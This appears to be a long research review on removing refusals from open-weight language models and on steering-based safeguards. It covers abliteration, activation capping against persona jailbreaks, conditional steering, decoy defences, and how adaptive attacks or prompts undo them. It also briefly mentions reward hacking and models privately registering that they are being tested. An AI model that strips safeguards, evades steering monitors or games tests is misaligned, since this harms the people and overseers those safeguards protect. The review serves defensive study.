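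Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share circuits in the model. The most and least harmful edits are evidence against this, because both were made to the same 9-billion-parameter Yi model. If removing refusal by itself harmed Yi's arithmetic, both edits should have lowered the score, but only one did. The other might have removed fewer refusals, but Young reports refusal rates for only one of the editing methods. The simplest explanation is that the damage depends on the particular edit.

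Whether the loss reflects reduced mathematical ability is also disputed. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a LessWrong forum post, calls such drops largely a measurement artefact but presents no evidence about mathematics. The suspicion is still reasonable, because Young used strict answer matching, which gives no credit for a correct calculation presented in an unexpected form. Each result also comes from a single run. Marking the same answers again with a more lenient rule would show how many of the 18.81 points reflect worse arithmetic. For now, the drop is strong evidence that the edit changed how Yi answers, but weaker evidence that Yi became worse at mathematics.

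### Decisions that no model refuses

An edit that only removed refusals would change nothing on a task the model never refuses. A July 2026 experiment tested this with stock-market forecasts. Original and edited versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model made 21,600 weekly predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. All the models used the same prompt and software, and none refused.

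Optimism, the outcome the experimenter had chosen in advance, was higher in the edited models by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. In exploratory analyses, the edited models also justified their forecasts at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty when told to criticise them. Confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The edited models' apparent advantage came from the general movement of the market, not from better judgement.

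Poorer instruction following did not explain why the models became more optimistic after they were edited to remove refusal. But all the edits came from one publisher, so that publisher's way of editing might have caused the optimism. Comparing these models with models given random edits of the same size would show whether removing refusal specifically is responsible.

Differences in setup can also easily be mistaken for side effects. While checking the experiment, the experimenter found that one pilot comparison had used models compressed in different ways, and that an outdated chat template had silently garbled the prompt. Someone who downloads an original model and an edited one and compares their answers may be measuring such differences rather than effects of the edit.

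### Truthfulness

The best-documented side effect of removing refusal is that models become less truthful. The standard test is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, such as whether juice fasts can detoxify the body, that each have a popular but false answer. Its multiple-choice version was the only benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues' edited models consistently did worse than the originals.

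*What does abliteration actually cost*, a hobbyist's experiment, tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B that had been edited to remove refusals and downloaded about 216,000 times. It scored only 0.66 points below the original on MMLU, but 6.87 points below it on TruthfulQA. The editor had chosen the refusal direction by a rule of thumb, without checking the result, so the hobbyist guessed that about three quarters of the loss came from carelessness.

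In *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, the hobbyist edited the same original model more carefully, comparing many candidate directions and choosing one that stopped refusals while barely changing the answers to harmless prompts. In a new test of all three models, the careless edit lowered the score by 7.02 points and the careful one by 6.16. The carefully edited model refused none of 39 harmful requests, compared with 7 for the carelessly edited model and 35 for the original, so its smaller drop in score did not come from removing fewer refusals.

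The hobbyist concludes that about 88% of the loss is intrinsic to removing refusal from this model. Two edits of one model can't establish that, since both remove a single direction made by averaging activations. According to *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss by about 40% with a direction found through gradient descent. So part of the loss depended on the choice of direction, at least in their models.

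That post follows up the hobbyist's experiments and examines what the lower scores mean. A known weakness of multiple-choice TruthfulQA is that people can often find the right answer without reading the question. For example, if two of the options are that you will fall into a lake and that you will drown, they support each other, so the remaining option is probably correct. The follow-up therefore used a version with only one true and one false answer, and recorded which one the model gave the higher probability. It also checked whether the edited models just favored fluent or familiar wording. Length, word frequency and fluency explained at most 3% of the variation between questions.

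In a second experiment, three of the models wrote their own answers to 790 questions. A language model compared each answer with TruthfulQA's reference answers, and an answer counted as false only if a second, stronger judge also marked it false.

| Model | Preferred the true answer, before → after | Free answers with a falsehood, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.9% → 46.3% | 18.6% → 30.6% |
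| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% → 42.4% | 42.2% → 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.3% → 51.7% | 31.5% → 30.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 45.6% → 44.6% | Not tested |

The edited Qwen model was less than 4 points worse at choosing between two answers, but its rate of false answers rose by 12 points when it answered freely. Only the original model answered truthfully in 115 cases, and only the edited model did in 20. False answers rose less in Llama and did not rise in Gemma. Much of the increase came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited model confidently named one.

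The follow-up also trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. On Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 0.873 before the edit and 0.867 after. The post interprets this as evidence that the model still represents the truth but has become more likely to say something else. As with Billa's classifiers, though, the model may not use the information the probe detects. The result does show that the edit did not erase that information, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the change in what the model says.

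A simpler explanation for part of the change may be that an edit that weakens refusal also makes a model less likely to say that something is unknown. Saying that nobody knows who wrote a tune is a little like declining to answer, and Joad and colleagues found that refusals of unanswerable questions partly share a direction with safety refusals. This explanation also fits the drop in words of uncertainty in the stock-market experiment, but it would not explain why Qwen also did worse when it only had to choose between two answers.

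The experiment on free answers was better designed than most hobbyist work. The predictions and analysis were fixed beforehand, with Gemma named as the model that should not change. But each model was edited only once, so the 12-point rise comes from a single edit of Qwen. Agreement between the judge and human labels was moderate, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The post also carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong, under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The notice concerns the writing, not the data, but it means the post lacks even the informal review that forum readers provide.

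The peer-reviewed papers are better evidence that a loss exists than of how large it is. The hobbyist's post puts Arditi and colleagues' losses at 1 to 5.4 points, and the follow-up puts them at 1.0 to 3.5. The 6.16-point loss on Qwen3.5-27B is above both ranges. The follow-up also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found a loss of 8.3 points on a Gemma model, though its own tests found none. Wollschläger and colleagues used the flawed multiple-choice format, which may explain the difference, but nobody has run both formats on the same edited Gemma. It is therefore fairly safe to expect some loss of truthfulness in many models, but the size of that loss in written answers still needs independent replication.

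### Which tests catch the damage?

Qwen's edit looked clean by the usual check. People who remove refusals often measure KL divergence on harmless prompts and treat a low value as a sign that the rest of the model is intact. For this edit it was only 0.034. The formula is

KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

where P(i) is the original model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the edited model's.

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.55 and the false one 0.45, and an edit swaps the two probabilities. The model now prefers the false answer, but the KL divergence is only 0.55 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.55), or about 0.02. If this happens on one question in twenty and nothing else changes, the average KL divergence over all the questions is about 0.001. Now suppose a model begins its answers with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and an edit swaps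 these figures. The KL divergence is about 1.76, although the answers may be just as good.

Young's results suggest this is a practical problem. The table shows three models edited in the same way, with KL divergence measured on the first token of answers to 100 harmless prompts.

| Model | KL divergence | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | −4.47 points |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | −18.81 points |
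| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | −0.15 points |

Mistral has the highest KL divergence but lost almost nothing in mathematics, while DeepSeek has the lowest and lost more than 4 points. Three models are too few for a general rule, but they show that a low KL divergence does not guarantee that an edit preserves mathematics performance. Many editing methods also choose the edit with the lowest KL divergence, so for those methods a low value is not an independent check.

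A very high KL divergence is still a useful warning, because it shows that something about the output has changed a lot. The measure would be more informative if it were taken on the prompts of interest and over whole answers. The follow-up predicts that KL divergence would stay small even on the TruthfulQA questions, but did not measure this.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from steering, as Harabor and colleagues warned. MMLU scores hardly changed when Izawa and colleagues' steered models stopped writing coherently, or when Qwen3.5-27B became less truthful. The two-answer version of TruthfulQA did show Qwen's drop in truthfulness, but the drop was only about a third as large as in written answers.

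The tests that caught the damage were closer to the way people ordinarily use a model. Judges who read whole answers noticed incoherent text and invented details. Tests with both harmful and harmless requests showed changes in how readily a model refuses, and requests for forecasts, which no model refuses, showed a shift in optimism. None of these tests can replace the others, because a model can write fluently and still be less truthful or easier to misuse.

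People probably rely on the weaker tests because they take less time and money. The hobbyist scored three models on multiple-choice TruthfulQA in about 21 minutes for $1.20. Testing free-form answers required generating hundreds of texts per model, running two judges and having people label a sample to check the judges.

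## Can steering serve as a safeguard?

Developers could use steering vectors for safety by editing a model's activations while it answers users, by steering it during training so that it doesn't pick up a bad trait, or by reading its activations without changing them. The first use is the most demanding, because the edit has to work on each input without damaging the text.

### The Assistant Axis

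Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to the helpful character chat models normally play. With Claude's help they listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then answered the same 240 questions in every role and also as themselves. Averaging the activations over the answers in which a model stayed in character gave a vector for each role. Then

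Assistant Axis = mean activation when the model answers as itself − mean of the role vectors

A separate analysis supports this choice. In all three models, the role vectors vary most along a direction that runs from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant lies almost at the reviewer and consultant end. The Assistant Axis points largely the same way, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle of each model.

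Lu and colleagues use the axis to measure persona drift, a model's movement away from its assistant character during a conversation. Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them well away from it, although the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them.

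"Drift" may be a slightly misleading name, because the models seem to react to each message more than they shift gradually. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but very little of the change from the previous answer. In one conversation, practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual character after a jailbreak.

The axis measures how unlike the assistant a character is, which moderately predicts how often it gives harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked a harmful question, the model's position on the axis before the question correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

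### Activation capping

Activation capping raises an activation's component along the Assistant Axis when it falls below a set floor, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

They tested capping on a Qwen and a Llama model with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character likely to comply. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on four benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut would leave about 26% to 36%, which is a large improvement but still far too many harmful answers for capping to be the only safeguard.

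The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of floors and layers and chose the best one using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that produced the result. Testing on new jailbreaks would give a fairer estimate.

Capping may also intervene more often than its description implies. The floor lies close to the default assistant's average, so much ordinary assistant text must fall slightly below it. The benchmarks suggest this does little harm, but none of them tests fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its assistant character. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant end.

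Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations with capping. In one, the uncapped Qwen model encouraged a user's growing belief in a hidden theory of AI consciousness, even after the user mentioned worried relatives, while the capped model hedged. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model treated it as a possible emergency. These examples show that capping can improve answers in high-stakes conversations, but the replays reused the original user messages, and a real user would have reacted to the new answers. None of the models was a frontier or reasoning model.

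### Steering only when a detector fires

Adding the refusal direction on every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Conditional steering is designed to avoid this by using a detector that determines, from the model's activations, whether to steer or how strongly.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods can repair specific failures. They collected harmful requests that a given model had answered, then generated two sets of similar prompts for each request. One set kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, for example by paraphrasing or translating the request. The other was harmless but reused the request's structure or its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the first set and answer the second. The table shows results for two of the four models in the main test, each with 50 failures.

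| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU change | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| Always steer | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| Steer if a detector fires (CAST) | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Vary strength with signs of harm (AdaSteer) | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
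| Learn how strongly to steer (AlphaSteer) | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |

Every selective method refused fewer harmless requests than constant steering did, with little or no drop on Llama in refusals of harmful ones. Even so, CAST raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts from about 3% to 29%. Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so the score again did not reflect a serious side effect. These harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so most users would see fewer needless refusals, but people who work in medicine or computer security routinely write such prompts.

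*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for CAST. On the same Llama model, CAST cut accuracy on GSM8K from 74.6% to 0.4% because its detector misclassified ordinary mathematics problems as harmful requests. The two results may be compatible, since Canesse and colleagues tuned every method on separate validation data and measured MMLU instead of word problems. Kwon and colleagues were also testing CAST as a competitor to their own method. Even so, a detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts in one collection can fail badly on prompts of another kind.

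Their own detector measures how closely the activation points along the refusal direction, averaged over all layers, and fires when the average is above zero. GSM8K accuracy with this detector stayed within half a point of the original on both main models. On Llama, the detector caught 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests that set it off were harmful. The 95.9% figure depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set, which was about four in ten. That figure and the detector's overall accuracy imply false alarms on about 2% of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the detector would catch about 77 of the 100 harmful ones and fire on about 2,100 harmless ones.

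When the detector fires, ALTSTEER first pushes the model toward refusing, then gradually toward explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. On Llama, the share of answers to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, while the refusal rate hardly changed. But the share of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Since the steered model also offered alternatives much more often, unsafe ones rose from about 2% of all answers to about 13%. Steering therefore made refusals more helpful, with no clear gain in security. These figures leave out unsafe answers that offer no alternative, so they can't be used to determine whether the model became less safe overall.

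In principle, the detector could also miss successful jailbreaks, because it fires when the model already leans toward refusing, which a successful jailbreak prevents. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal, so a detector for harm itself would avoid this problem. However, Kwon and colleagues report that a detector based on typical harmful and harmless prompts missed many adversarial ones.

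*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) attributes the inaccuracy of most conditional methods to fixed rules and on-off triggers. Its method adjusts steering strength continuously to each input, and the paper reports less toxic text without a loss of fluency. This should make mistakes less harmful when the false signal is weak, because the steering is then weak too, but a high-confidence error by the detector would still cause strong steering.

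### Steering during training

Subtracting a persona vector from a fine-tuned model makes it somewhat less capable, so Anthropic also tried preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait only during fine-tuning.

Steering a model toward sycophancy during fine-tuning can keep it from learning to be sycophantic. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation has a component of 3 along the sycophancy vector, and the model's own component is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a component of 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so the weights don't need to change to increase it. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the component returns to 1.

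Preventative steering works because the model does not have to learn the trait. Anthropic compares it to a vaccine, but the comparison is loose because a vaccine works by making the body learn something. In Anthropic's experiments, the method kept models behaving well after training on datasets that would otherwise have made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. MMLU scores fell little or not at all. MMLU is a weak test of written answers, but the method at least avoids one major source of incoherent text, since it does not change activations once the model is in use.

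The method requires developers to know which trait to guard against and to have a good vector for it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of making an evil vector gave quite different directions, so a model trained with one added may still learn evil along another. The strength of the vector also matters. If the developer in the example added 4 instead of 2, training would have to lower the model's own component to −1 to fit the data, and the finished model would be less agreeable than the original.

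The training method may also matter. Training on insecure code moved Qwen's activations toward the misalignment direction with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, so adding that direction during full fine-tuning should do little to reduce the training pressure toward misbehavior. Success with one training method is therefore weak evidence that steering will work with the other.

### Reading activations without changing them

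Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put more emphasis on reading activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

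In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary language by training two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

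A description can help rebuild an activation without being true, because training does not directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Probes are a simpler option. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

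Reading activations has an important advantage over steering them because a mistake does not damage the answer. A false alarm means someone has to do a needless review, while unnecessary steering can ruin a correct solution to a math problem. Directions also often work better for detecting a concept than for steering, although detectors can fail on new wordings, as one did in the sandbagging study.

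An operator with a detector accurate enough to decide when to steer could instead use it to block the answer or send the request to another model, so conditional steering has to offer an advantage over those options. ALTSTEER's advantage is that it produces a better refusal in a single pass, though Kwon and colleagues concede that rewriting the answer afterwards may give higher quality when the extra computation is acceptable.

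### Models that correct for steering

Steering could also fail as a safeguard because the model recovers from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 began to write about standing, sitting and lying down while explaining how to calculate probabilities. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still on.

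Llama 3.3 restarted 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in any of 7,892 trials. The count misses any recoveries that are not explicit in the model's output.

Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that began off-topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The steered model can apparently correct itself by responding to the off-topic text in its answer, without detecting the vector. But after a correction, it stayed on topic better than recent on-topic text alone could explain.

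All of these vectors pushed the model away from the question, hard enough to ruin most first attempts. A safety vector that makes an answer more cautious would give the model less to correct, so the 3.8% recovery rate may not apply. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could either protect a model from harmful steering or undo a safeguard. More worryingly, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when they added a prompt instruction to get back on track after going off-topic. A user can write such an instruction without access to the model's activations.

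*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts that the problem will grow with model size. The author tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into saying that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tested on the three smaller models, showed the same trend. The author worries that steering might soon be either too weak to work or strong enough to break the model.

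This is thin evidence for such a broad prediction. Commenters objected that the post used a very simple steering method, and one who used another method reported no clear limit in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The author came to think false facts are unusually hard to steer toward, perhaps because large models store facts in several places, but was still concerned about the difference between model sizes. Other results are also evidence against a general limit. Removing one direction suppressed refusals in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and steering changed the behaviour of the much larger GLM-5, though not always for the intended reason.

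### Who controls the intervention

Capping and conditional steering need extra code while the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that code out, so neither method can stop them from misusing it. Both methods can still help someone who runs the model and wants the protection, such as the developer of a counselling app. Preventative steering leaves its effect in the weights, so there is no code to remove, although further training could still change the model.

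Users of a hosted model send and receive text, and only the operator can change the activations or the code that edits them. This is true of both closed models and open-weight models that a company runs on its own servers. The objection that anyone can switch steering off is therefore weak for hosted models, but users might still get around steering with a prompt.

Failures on individual inputs matter more in a safeguard than in a benchmark, because an attacker can search for them. Tan and colleagues found anti-steerable questions for every behaviour they tested. Suppose a model has been trained to refuse harmful requests but still complies with 10% of them, and capping stops 60% of those. The attacker's success rate per attempt falls from 10% to 4%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is still 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

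An imperfect layer of protection can still be useful. Most people who drift into a harmful conversation aren't looking for weaknesses, and a drop from 10% to 4% helps them. Steering also slows attackers down, and a host that monitors requests may notice their repeated attempts. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. If capping fails on exactly the requests that get past the model's training, it adds nothing. This is a particular risk for a detector that relies on the refusal direction, because the model's own refusals depend on the same signal.

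### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

A developer would normally try a system prompt first, because it takes little effort and prompting did better than existing steering methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But a user's jailbreak can outweigh a system prompt, since both are text input, whereas capping applies regardless of the input. This is a good argument for using capping against persona jailbreaks, though it needs a direct test. Lu and colleagues' main comparison is with the unmodified model, so it does not show whether a well-written prompt would have prevented as many harmful answers.

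Fine-tuning requires no extra code at run time and can teach more complicated behaviour than one direction can express. Canesse and colleagues note that it can be costly and may affect unrelated behaviours, but in their own results steering often affects unrelated behaviours too. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to imitate a skill without acquiring it. When McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction, it restarted its answer more often but was no more likely to improve it.

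Steering is most useful when a developer needs a quick fix or wants to adjust protection without retraining. For example, a hosted service could cap activations in emotional conversations but not when a user asks for fiction. Before relying on capping, the operator should compare it with a prompt and with a fine-tuned model on the same new conversations, counting both harmful answers and needless refusals.

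## Can developers and platforms keep refusals from being removed?

Developers have little control over how people use a model once its weights are published. Anyone with a copy can remove the refusal direction, the signal that most safety refusals depend on, and upload the edited model. Before releasing a model, developers can make this edit harder. Platforms can decide which edited models to host.

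### How many edited models are there?

Most counts of models with refusals removed come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and they vary with the search term and the date. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 under several labels, including "abliterated" and "uncensored". *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports 8,159 with "abliterated" in the name in September. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor and colleagues), published in November, reports more than 9,000 for the same word.

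*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour in 2025. That is more than the July 2026 count, so the audit probably used a wider definition. Only the last two of the four counts use the same search term, and they suggest growth of at least 10% in about two months.

These figures all count uploads. One edited model can appear several times in different compressed formats, while a search by name misses edited models whose names don't mention the edit. Upload counts are also a poor measure of use, although the models in the 2025 audit together had tens of millions of downloads, and more than half came in a format meant for ordinary computers. Edited models are a small share of the site, since 9,000 would be about 0.3% of the 3,273,389 public models that Faisal (2026) reports for 26 November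 2026 in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that the loss of refusals extends to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

### Training a model to refuse differently

A typical refusal begins with a stock phrase, so one signal just before the answer can determine whether the model refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned models to give longer refusals that first explain what is wrong with the request (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025). The refusal then depends on activations at many tokens, so the standard edit, which removes one direction, does less to stop it. In their tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, most refusals survived this edit. The defense requires an extra round of fine-tuning and gives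 users longer refusals.

Other defences change the model's activations during training. Circuit Breakers trains a model to redirect its activations when it receives a harmful request, and RepBend also reshapes them. LAT and ReFAT disturb the activations during training so that the model learns to refuse anyway. Each of the four methods takes 1 to 15 hours on a graphics processor for every setting a developer tries, and the developer has to repeat the work for every new version of a model.

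### Misleading the search for a direction

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) makes the refusal direction harder to find while leaving the model's refusals roughly unchanged. Muhamed and colleagues rewrite a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output so that they produce a large signal on harmful prompts, perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones then mostly finds this decoy.

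Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the difference between the two averages is (2, 0). If the decoy adds (0, 10) on harmful prompts, the difference becomes (2, 10). Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 2/√104, or about 0.2, where it used to be 1. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

overlap with refusal ≤ r / (D − s)

Here D is the strength of the decoy, s is the strength of everything else in the difference, and r is the part of s that concerns refusal. In the example, r and s are both 2 and D is 10, so the overlap can be at most 2/8 = 0.25. The formula limits where the attacker's direction points, but it does not guarantee that the model still refuses after the edit, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

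Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO most thoroughly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first two columns of results show how many harmful requests the model answered after two kinds of attack: the standard removal of a single direction, and the best of 200 attempts by an automated tool that edits the weights. The last column shows how many harmless prompts that sound harmful each model answered without being attacked.

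| Defence | Standard removal | Automated tool | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

The decoys have to be well chosen, because the standard attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time with random perpendicular decoys. LAT looks strong in the first column partly because it makes the model refuse almost everything that sounds suspicious. DDO has a smaller side effect of this sort, and it lowered the MMLU score from 68.1 to 66.8. RepBend resisted the automated tool much better than DDO. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many parameters, which makes it harder to edit out. Training on longer refusals is based on the same idea.

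DDO's main advantage is that it takes little computation. One run takes about two minutes, requires no fine-tuning, and adds no computation when the model is in use. Muhamed and colleagues made 30 runs per model to find good settings, so an hour per model is a more realistic figure. On five other model families, they tried only three to five settings for each competing defence, which may partly explain why their results were uneven. RepBend, for example, let through no harmful requests after the standard attack on a Yi model but 81% on a Mistral model. DDO let through fewer than 10% on all six families.

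The results are much worse against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. In the worst case, the attacked Llama model answered 65% of harmful requests with DDO, 58% with RepBend, 60% with ReFAT and 75% with Circuit Breakers. The 65% comes from a version of DDO with eight groups of decoy neurons, while the version in the table has one, so a developer can't expect both the 1.8% and the 65% from the same model. Adding groups helps against more elaborate attacks but weakens each decoy. In a separate comparison, going from one group to four raised the success rate of the simplest attack from 10% to 27%.

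The result is also limited because Muhamed and colleagues did not test attackers who train the model further, and they assumed that the attacker has only the defended version. That assumption holds if the developer applies DDO before first releasing the model. They also recommend DDO to hosting platforms, but if the original model is already public, hardening it protects only the people who use the hardened copy.

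### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data and training models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch. They then trained the models further on the missing subject, a kind of attack that the DDO experiments leave out. The filtered models resisted this attack for a long time and were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

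Filtering the pretraining data is probably the most durable of these defences, because editing activations cannot bring back knowledge that the weights don't contain. But the developer must filter before pretraining, so it can't protect existing models. It also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies with the request.

Filtering training data works better for biological weapons than for attack software. Knowledge about biological weapons is largely found in specialised texts that most users never need. Writing attack software relies mostly on ordinary programming and knowledge of how systems fail, so filtering these out would also make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs.

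### An agent that restored refusals

Refusals can also be restored. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a forum post from November 2026, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model whose refusals had been removed. Over 12 hours, the agent repeatedly wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them and scored the result on 338 questions. Each attempt started from the same edited model, so the agent could make progress only by writing better examples. Its final choice was a version fine-tuned on 1,098 conversations.

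Skye and Eam then tested that version on 337 questions the agent had not used, and another model graded each answer three times.

| Share of judgements | Original Gemma | Refusals removed | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a harmful request | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refused a harmless request | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The restored model was safer than Google's original on these questions, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often. Its rate of 7.2% exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set in advance, five percentage points above the 0% rate of the model without refusals. The new questions came from the same two public collections as the agent's practice questions and left out biology and medicine, so the 0.2% may not hold for other kinds of request.

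The method helps only people who want the refusals back. Someone who chose an edited model because it doesn't refuse has no reason to use the method, and most people who do want refusals can download the original model. It could still help a company that wants an edited model for another reason, such as its extra training on a particular task, and wants to make it safe before offering it to customers. Skye and Eam did not test whether the restored refusals would survive a second removal. There is little reason to expect that they would, because the method used ordinary fine-tuning, which was not meant to resist removal.

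### Platform rules

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals does not necessarily fit that description. In early October 2026 the platform took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The publisher of the edited version had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Other edited models from the same publisher stayed up, as did models that other publishers advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed that model and not the others.

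From the outside, the rule seems to depend on how a publisher describes a model. If so, a publisher can comply by changing the description and leaving the weights as they are. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to write. A platform could measure how often a model refuses, but base models without safety training may refuse as rarely as models whose refusals have been removed, and researchers have many ordinary uses for base models.

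Enforcement against malware has been faster and more complete. On 27 November 2026, a security researcher published a scan of every public model on Hugging Face that identified five uploads with malicious files. Two carried a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five within two days (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). A trojan is easier to act on because a scanner can find it without anyone having to guess the publisher's intent. At least four of the five uploads had names that advertised a lack of refusals, so the uploaders were apparently targeting people who look for such models.

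Even this takedown was incomplete. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and Cornelißen found an exact copy of one malicious file still available on another site. Removing an edited model from one platform would likewise not affect downloaded copies or copies on other sites.

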